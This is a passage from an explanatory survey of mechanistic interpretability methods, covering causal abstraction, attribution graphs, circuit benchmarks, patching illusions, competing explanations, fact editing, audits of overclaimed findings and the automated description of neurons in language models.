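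Causal abstraction adds swaps that should change the answer. Researchers write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, and match each variable to certain activations. They then make the same swap in the program and in the network. Mueller and colleagues give the example of taking the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, and using it in 17 + 25. The program now outputs 32 instead of 42. If the network also answers 32 after the matching swap, this supports the claim that the activations represent the carry. Over many pairs of inputs, the score is:

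interchange intervention accuracy = share of swaps after which the program and the network agree

The team tested this hypothesis on two models. The best score for any layer was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, and 44% in Gemma 2 2B, which the team considers no better than chance. Either these models have no variable for the carry, or they store it in a form that the methods couldn't find. For multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, the hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. The best scores for the position were much higher, between 91% and 100% in three models.

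Most of these scores come from distributed alignment search, a method that trains directions in the activations to behave like the variable. More flexible methods can score higher. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer method raised the best score for isolating a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B from 64% to 79%, though the score for the carry stayed at 65%. The paper also warns that a sufficiently flexible method can find a variable that isn't in the model, which is one way a false claim can pass.

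### Attribution graphs

All these tests need a hypothesis, and a production model has too many features for researchers to guess which ones matter. Attribution graphs are a way to generate hypotheses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds them:

1. Train a network of features to imitate the model's feedforward layers, and use it in their place. The result is the replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts.
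2. For one prompt, add back the remaining error at every layer, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The outputs now match exactly, but only because the researchers have forced them to.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
4. Remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
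5. Group similar features by hand and label them.
6. Change the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

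They tested this in Haiku itself by suppressing these features and adding a feature for "green" at the line break, which changed the probability of the last word. The same edit had no effect at any other position. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. It often rewrote the whole line so that the new ending made sense.

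| Claimed step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sound of "grab it" activates rhyme features | The graph, which describes the replacement model |
| The rhyme features activate "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break | The graph; the team also changed rhyme features in Haiku, but measured the effect on the last word |
| The planned word influences earlier words in the line, such as "like" | The graph, and edits in Haiku |
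| The planned word determines the last word | The graph, and edits in Haiku |
| Attention carries the plan from the line break to the end of the line | No explanation of why the heads attend there, because the graph copies the attention patterns |

Some checks in the original model are weaker than they appear. During an edit, Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer automatically match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

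Predictions about the output can also be only partly right. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98. The answer ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. These experiments support the claim that Haiku calculates the last digit separately, but they don't support an exact account of how it does so.

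It is unclear how widely models plan their rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, whereas Ma and Rui found that only one of their models relied on rhyme information at the end of the first line. The results may differ because *What's the plan?* used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Steering strongly towards a rhyme can change the last word even if the model's own activations at that point normally have little influence on it. Patching uses activations the model itself produces, so it gives better evidence of what the model normally does.

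Other researchers can now build these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version of the tools for open models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by several organisations. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain the attention patterns that the original graphs took as given.

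### Benchmarks

To find out whether a method recovers the right circuit, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. InterpBench is a collection of such networks, each built from a short program. Software turns the program into the weights of a transformer, and training then produces a second transformer that does the same computation with more natural weights.

Circuit-finding methods score each connection by how likely it is to be in the circuit. A common measure of success is the chance that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, two new methods reached medians of 0.946 and 0.950 on 16 networks. The first learned from other networks with known circuits, so nobody knows whether it would work as well on ordinary language models.

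Patching every connection exactly can be worse at finding a circuit than a quick approximation. Mueller and colleagues trained a network with a known circuit for the indirect-object task. The best approximate method scored 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Exact patching is slow, so the team had to use fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss the effects of changing several together.

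For ordinary models, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) measures faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference, and "nothing" means that every part has been replaced. A circuit with f = 1 matches the model's preference for the right answer. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, the benchmark tests circuits of many sizes and averages the distance between f and 1, so a perfect method would score 0.

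By November 2025, the best scores for Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better) were 0.01 for indirect objects, 0.00 for arithmetic, 0.09 for multiple-choice questions about colours, 0.11 for easy science questions and 0.18 for harder ones. Random circuits scored about 0.74. Arad and colleagues found no single best method. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) has since reported results comparable to those of the leading methods on three tasks.

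The arithmetic results show that researchers can find a circuit without being able to explain it. They can identify the parts of Llama that produce its answers almost perfectly by this measure, but the same benchmark gives only faint evidence that any of those parts represents a carry. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that MIB's circuits consist of large components such as whole attention heads. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, and proposes one that tests whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do.

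MIB's second score is the average of f itself, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The best method for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small scored 2.43, meaning that its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model does, presumably because they left out parts that work against it. Such circuits show which parts help the model do the task, but they do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

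Even a good faithfulness score can point to the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automated methods had found in language models. Even with resampling, the circuit that matched the model's answers less well got the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They attribute this to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the parts that remain. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. However, their measure of how well a circuit matches the model also uses resampling, and it counts only the top answer, while faithfulness compares all the probabilities, so some disagreement between the two is to be expected.

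The choice of ablation can matter even more than the metric. On a task about completing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resampling ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of entire methods, so scores from different papers often can't be compared.

### What a passed test supports

A passed intervention test supports a claim of this form: in this model, on these inputs, replacing these activations with values from this source changed the output by this amount, and a suitable control changed it less. Each kind of test then supports something more specific:

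- **Activation patching:** the activations influence the output on the inputs tested.
- **Faithfulness:** the circuit is enough to preserve the behaviour, on average, when the chosen replacements take the place of everything else.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model respond alike to the removals that the researchers tried.
- **Minimality:** every part of the circuit makes a difference under at least one of the conditions tested.
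- **Causal scrubbing:** the details that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant make little difference to average performance.
- **Causal abstraction:** the chosen activations behave like the variable in the hypothesis for the swaps tested.

None of these tests rules out other explanations that might predict the same results, or shows that the hypothesis holds for other inputs. Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve examples to fit a formula for how much certain heads attend to matching examples. The formula correctly predicted the attention in prompts with only one example of each kind, which they had not used for fitting, but it failed on prompts with more than twelve examples.

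## How a false claim about a mechanism can pass its tests

If researchers change part of a network and the output changes as they predicted, they usually conclude that the part does what they thought. They can be wrong even if they ran the experiment correctly. The change may have had an effect that never occurs in a normal run, or the same result may fit other explanations equally well.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

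Researchers often patch an activation along a single direction, rather than replacing the whole activation, to try to isolate one concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a route the model does not normally use.

To patch along a direction v, which is an arrow of length one, researchers measure how far both activations extend along it and move the original by the difference:

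patched activation = original + (source's extent along v − original's extent along v) × v

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. On natural inputs it is always (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on which of two names comes first in a sentence. The rest of the network uses only the second number, which is always 0 on these inputs, so the layer doesn't affect the output.

Now someone patches from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1), scaled to length one. The original has a component of 0.71 along the diagonal and the source has −0.71, so the patch changes the component by −1.41, which subtracts 1 from both numbers. The result is (0, −1), and the output changes from 0 to −1. The reverse patch gives (0, 1). The output follows the order of the names, so the diagonal seems to carry information about that order.

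| Patch from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) | Result | Number the network reads |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, −1) | −1 |

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second can affect the output but is the same for every natural input. Patching along the diagonal changes both, so a difference in the first number moves the second to a value that no natural input produces.

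In GPT-2 Small, the 3,072 neurons of a feedforward layer feed into a list of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues studied a layer that, according to the original work on the indirect-object circuit, contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the names in this layer, and another in the model's running list after it. They then measured the percentage of the right name's lead that patching each direction removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

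| Patch | Feedforward layer | Running list after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running list, where "later steps" means the three name mover heads, the direction passes every check. In the feedforward layer, most of the effect comes from a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly increases the correct name's lead.

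Overfitting does not explain the result, because the team tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Since a random layer has learned nothing about names, the success of such a patch is not evidence that a layer has learned something about them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

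Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that these results are discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons, and that calling them illusions is a mistake.

In the two-number example, the activation (1, 0) is the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½). Both parts carry the order of the names, but the first adds ½ to the output and the second subtracts ½, so they cancel. The patch reverses only the first part, so the output becomes −½ − ½ = −1. On this description, the layer does contain a pathway for the order of the names, along with a second pathway that cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they doubt that almost every feedforward layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain a pair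 of pathways that cancel exactly.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions would wrongly reject a sound direction. In their example, a network turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries x. When the input is 1, patching in the third number from a run with input 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, the patch gives only 1.8, which looks like an illusion. But they get 1.8 only because they don't rescale the remaining vector to length one, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 and the direction passes.

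Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is better. The patch in the feedforward layer made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a score based on the right answer's lead can fall by half when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no behaviour. Here the lead was much larger, with odds of typically about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that lead on the logarithmic scale reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. Anyone who required most answers to change would have rejected this direction despite its substantial effect.

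Repeating the search gave almost the same numbers, with about 70% of answers changing for the running list and 4% for the feedforward layer. Both sides therefore agree about where the model keeps the order of the names, but they disagree about what to call the other direction. Whatever that direction is called, the patch does not show that the model uses it in normal runs.

### Many explanations for one small network

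Several explanations can fit the results of an intervention, even one that uses only normal pathways. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one.

Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried to explain it in two ways:

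- They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.
- They wrote down two different algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the swap tests of causal abstraction perfectly, with 159 successful matches in total.

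One neuron can be read as computing two different functions. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if outputs above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if only outputs above 1.5 do.

Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only in parts that add nothing, since the count includes every circuit that works. But the team reports that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the explanations to one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after four gates.

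A false claim can also pass a swap test if the rule that translates activations into the hypothesis's variables is too flexible. Researchers normally allow only linear rules, which read each variable from fixed directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some rule will make any network match any algorithm. They then fitted flexible rules to language models with random weights and scored 100% on the indirect-object task. Because these models had learned nothing, the match must have come from the rules.

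Linear rules avoid this problem, but they assume that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues found that the rules needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. The complexity of the rule is therefore part of the evidence, though nobody has a principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

### Competing circuits in language models

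Researchers can exhaustively test a small group of neurons, though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B, an open model, answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but that removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba". When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons instead, the probability of "Scar" stayed at 0.91.

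*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied similar questions in three smaller models. Each question required two steps, such as finding the hero of a film and then the hero's enemy. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the first step alone. The models then preferred the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference, so a researcher who found one of them could have reported it as the mechanism.

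Overwriting the 12 neurons with activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85 to 92% of the right answer's lead. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying a new one.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must produce almost the same output.

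Researchers disagree about whether the competing circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures carry out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and reports that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. If the circuits do work differently, the analyst's choices affect which mechanism the paper describes, not just which parts appear in the diagram.

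A circuit can also combine several mechanisms that look like one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's inputs. A circuit fitted to all the variants together may be faithful only because it combines their separate circuits.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

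On a pragmatic view, none of this matters as long as an explanation helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues give the example of physicists using both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. They leave open whether interpretability needs unique explanations. For anyone who wants uniqueness, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

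Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on tested inputs may not last. They cite edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. Explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree about these cases. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the whole set of explanations the evidence leaves open, and to claim only what those explanations share.

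Whether a mechanism needs to be unique depends on the claim. If someone says that four neurons are enough to change an answer, the claim is still true if four others would also change it. But a developer who deletes a circuit to remove a dangerous ability needs to know that no other circuit can produce that ability.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and when researchers test each one separately, a few will seem to respond by chance. The spots disappeared when the team corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this experiment.

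Language models offer even more opportunities for chance findings. If someone tests 10,000 features unrelated to deception, using a test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about ten will pass.

A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon, because it has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues used this control for sparse autoencoders in 2025. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic interpretability ratings of features can be high even on random structure. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature can respond to the word "rabbit" because the word was in the prompt. A high rating is therefore evidence of something learned only if it is clearly higher than the rating for a random network.

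For circuits, the usual control is a random set with the same number of parts, which also allows a simple statistical test. In Yavuz's two-step questions, the chosen neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons changed it in none. With one random group per question, the true rate for random neurons is at most about 9% at 95% confidence, so the chosen neurons are clearly unusual.

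But this test rules out only the possibility that any neurons would have the same effect. Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that passing it can be weak evidence of what the neurons do. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, where the lead fell by 24%. These results don't establish that the neurons store or retrieve capitals, though that would have been a natural conclusion.

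Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons produce nearly the same values for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depends on this constant signal, but there is no sign that it contains information about a particular country. Zero ablation, a random control and new questions all failed to reveal this.

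*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a related problem in five models. Circuits made of large components shared many parts across examples of a task, and removing these parts did more damage than removing a random set of the same size. But circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same components. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. Showing that a circuit is specific to a task therefore requires comparing it with circuits for other tasks as well as with random ones.

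### Editing a fact in the wrong layer

Successful editing might seem to be the best confirmation that researchers have found where a model stores a fact. Suppose patching points to a certain layer, and a change to that layer's weights makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes edits of this kind:

new weights = old weights + a bᵀ

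Here b is chosen to pick out activations that represent the Eiffel Tower, and a is what the layer adds to its output when those activations occur. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

Makelov and colleagues explain this by the same mechanism as their patching illusion. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, they found directions along which a patch made the model name another landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect. They also showed that slightly more general patches could closely imitate ROME edits in a wide range of layers. When they removed the corresponding part of these patches, the patches achieved less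 than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. Evidently, an edit can make the model produce a new answer through a layer that had no role in recalling the old one.

Wu and colleagues object that the patches for facts prove little, because the team fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction fitted this way can succeed by always returning the second fact's answer. The criticism of the patches is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding of Hase and colleagues, which came from edits.

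The location within the model may not matter to someone who only wants a different answer. But editing a single fact often fails to change related facts that should change too. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still say that it is in France.

### Comparing 186 claims with their evidence

Two audits from 2026 looked at how interpretability papers describe their evidence. In February, Joshi and colleagues reported on 186 claims from 50 papers. They rated the method behind each claim and the wording of the claim on the same three levels:

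| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, lists of texts that activate a feature | "predicts", "correlates with" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method. Most of these were one level too high, typically because a paper had patched some activations and then written about "the circuit". In 12.4% of claims, the gap was two levels, as when a paper trains a probe and says that the model "encodes" a concept. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space is not the reason. Papers about finding circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

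Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims with human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus, rated the same claims from fixed instructions. Their agreement was 0.66 on the methods, above the minimum of 0.6 that the team had set in advance, but only 0.56 on the wording. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus found gaps in 42% of claims when it worked from the fixed instructions, well below the headline figure. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them, mostly to where in the paper a claim appeared. The models may also share biases from their training data, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are right.

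The result also depends on what words like "encodes" mean. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read a concept from the activations. The audit puts the word on the highest level, but the checklist at the end of the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The audit also did not lower a claim's level for hedges such as "may encode". When the team stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%.

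The audit supports only the conclusion that about half of the claims can give readers a stronger impression than the method justifies. Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not show that the findings are unreliable, and several groups had replicated the results of one of the papers with inflated wording. The team did not choose the papers at random, so the figure may not hold for the whole field.

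### Looking for stated assumptions

In May, Lin and Liu asked whether papers state the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal conclusion. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Because that audit relied on one person's judgement, they added a second audit of 30 papers with two human coders.

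The coders again found no dedicated section on assumptions, but they had read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract is unlikely to show whether the paper has such a section, so this result adds little to the first audit.

The second audit gives more detail on what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, in which a paper presents a good score, such as one for faithfulness, as if it established the cause. They found this in 19 of the 30 papers when they resolved disagreements between the two coders leniently, and in 26 when they resolved them strictly. The coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The practice was least common in work on activation patching, where it appeared in two of seven papers under the lenient rule. Lin and Liu attribute this partly to the debate about illusions. If they are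 right, published criticism has already changed how people report patching.

### What a report of a mechanism should include

Lin and Liu want conferences to require five things of a paper that makes a causal claim:

1. The abstract says whether the claim is about cause or only association.
2. It names the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. The main text lists the assumptions, with reasons to believe them.
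4. For each core assumption, the paper gives a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for assumptions that could really fail.

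Authors can use Joshi and colleagues' checklist to check one claim at a time. They compare the level of the method with that of the wording, then strengthen the method or weaken the wording. They also state what they varied to test the result and the scope of the claim, such as "GPT-2 Small, English subject-verb agreement".

Thresholds fixed in advance stop authors from changing the criteria after seeing the results, but they test an explanation only if it could have failed them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four for a transformer with about 104,000 weights that processes brackets. Three were nearly impossible to fail, because the explanation came from the network's own weights and so matched them by construction, and because the method for predicting the effects of edits was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. Only the comparison with the intended algorithm was a real test, and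 there the error was 1.74 times the limit. The paper acknowledges all this. The same thresholds became informative when the author applied the explanation to separately trained copies of the network, where the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.52 to 0.69, below the required 0.99.

Held-out inputs protect against overfitting, but they will not expose an error that they share with the original inputs. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search overfits when the training sentences contain only a few names. However, their illusory direction also worked on new sentences, just as the constant neurons in Yavuz's experiment worked on new capitals.

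Each of these two errors was exposed by an experiment for which a specific rival explanation predicted a different result. If neurons retrieve capitals, swapping in their activations from a question about another country should disturb the answer, but if they supply a constant, the swap should have no effect. If a direction carries the order of the names in normal runs, it should still work without the part that later steps ignore, but if the patch has activated a dormant pathway, most of the effect should vanish. Authors can name such rivals before they run the experiment and list those they have not ruled out, though the list will seldom be complete. Even the exclusive-or network, which has only six hidden neurons, has 85 circuits with more than 45,000 consistent interpretations in total.

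## Explanations written in words

A researcher who concludes that a neuron "retrieves capitals" has put an explanation into words, and the earlier example of neurons that supply a constant shows that such words can be wrong even when the experiments behind them succeed. Language models now write explanations like this in large numbers. They come in three kinds, which make different claims about a network:

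- A description of a neuron or feature states what activates it or what it contributes to the output, such as "activates on words about rabbits". It covers every input in some distribution.
- A reading is a text that a second model writes about activations from one input, such as "the next line will end with 'rabbit'".
- A self-explanation is a model's own account of its reasons, such as "I chose 'rabbit' because it rhymes with 'grab it'".

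All three could be true of the same couplet, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A model could write that self-explanation from general knowledge of poetry, without using any trace of how it chose the word.

### Scoring a description

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 saw passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system that describes the features of sparse autoencoders and scores the results. To score a description, researchers usually give it to a judge model that has not seen the activations, and set one of three tasks:

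- Detection: the judge predicts whether the neuron will fire in a given passage.
- Simulation: the judge predicts how strongly it will fire at every token, and researchers compare these numbers with the real ones.
- Input synthesis: the judge writes new text that should activate the neuron, and researchers run the text through the network to find out whether it does.

A detection score depends on which passages the judge has to tell apart. Suppose a neuron fires only for Colorado, but its description is "names of US states". If the other passages are random text, few of them mention any state, so the judge will usually be right. Passages about Texas and Utah would expose the mistake.

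The score also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and a judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick 4,995 that don't, so only about 2% of its picks would be right.

A description that passes input synthesis names something that activates the neuron, but may not name everything that does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. Someone who knew only about Colorado could still write text that activates this neuron very strongly. Simulation is more demanding because the judge has to predict the activation strength correctly at every token, but a test that uses only strong activations will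 still miss whatever the neuron does at lower levels.

### When the strongest examples mislead

Which texts activate a neuron most strongly depends on the dataset researchers search. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme within one dataset, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme in another. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covered only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, a neuron that responds to any list of names would seem to be about football in a dataset of match reports and about cinema in a dataset of film reviews.

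Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in 2023. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires for all texts about a concept and for no others. They also tested whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

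A single phrase may not fit a neuron that responds to several distinct patterns. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing one description on such a neuron produces a vague generalisation that captures none of the patterns.

Another reason is that a neuron's inputs may not reveal what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, and someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics.

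### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned from neurons to features because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts.

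Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole because the two can respond to different things. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

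According to the essay, most of what looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts develops in small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

By contrast, the 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, a correlation above 0.7 between simulated and real activations. The two figures differ in the model, the tools and the definition of success, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much neurons or tools have improved. A neuron could easily have one main function without having a description good enough to predict its activation at every token.

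Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether the neuron has one job or several depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broad a concept can be. An automated tool also gave this neuron "unrelated" jobs because it used only the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

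The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues gives more precise measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feedforward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The team reports three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
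- Most neurons have either one mode or a single mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. A mode is a group of cases in which the neuron plays a similar role, judged by what activates it and which later neurons use its output.
- AI agents wrote descriptions from which a judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones, this undid 73% of the damage from ablation that could be undone. The descriptions also led to new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

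The simulation result is the most informative of these because the team put the predicted numbers back into the network and measured whether they could replace the neuron's real activations. The result for weak activations is an average, and a small average rise in loss can include large rises on a few tokens. If the normal loss is 2 nats per token (a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms), a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. If all of that rise fell on one token in 100, the loss there would rise by 5.8 nats, and the model would give the right token about 330 times less probability. Those tokens might be the ones that matter for a claim about rare dangerous behaviour.

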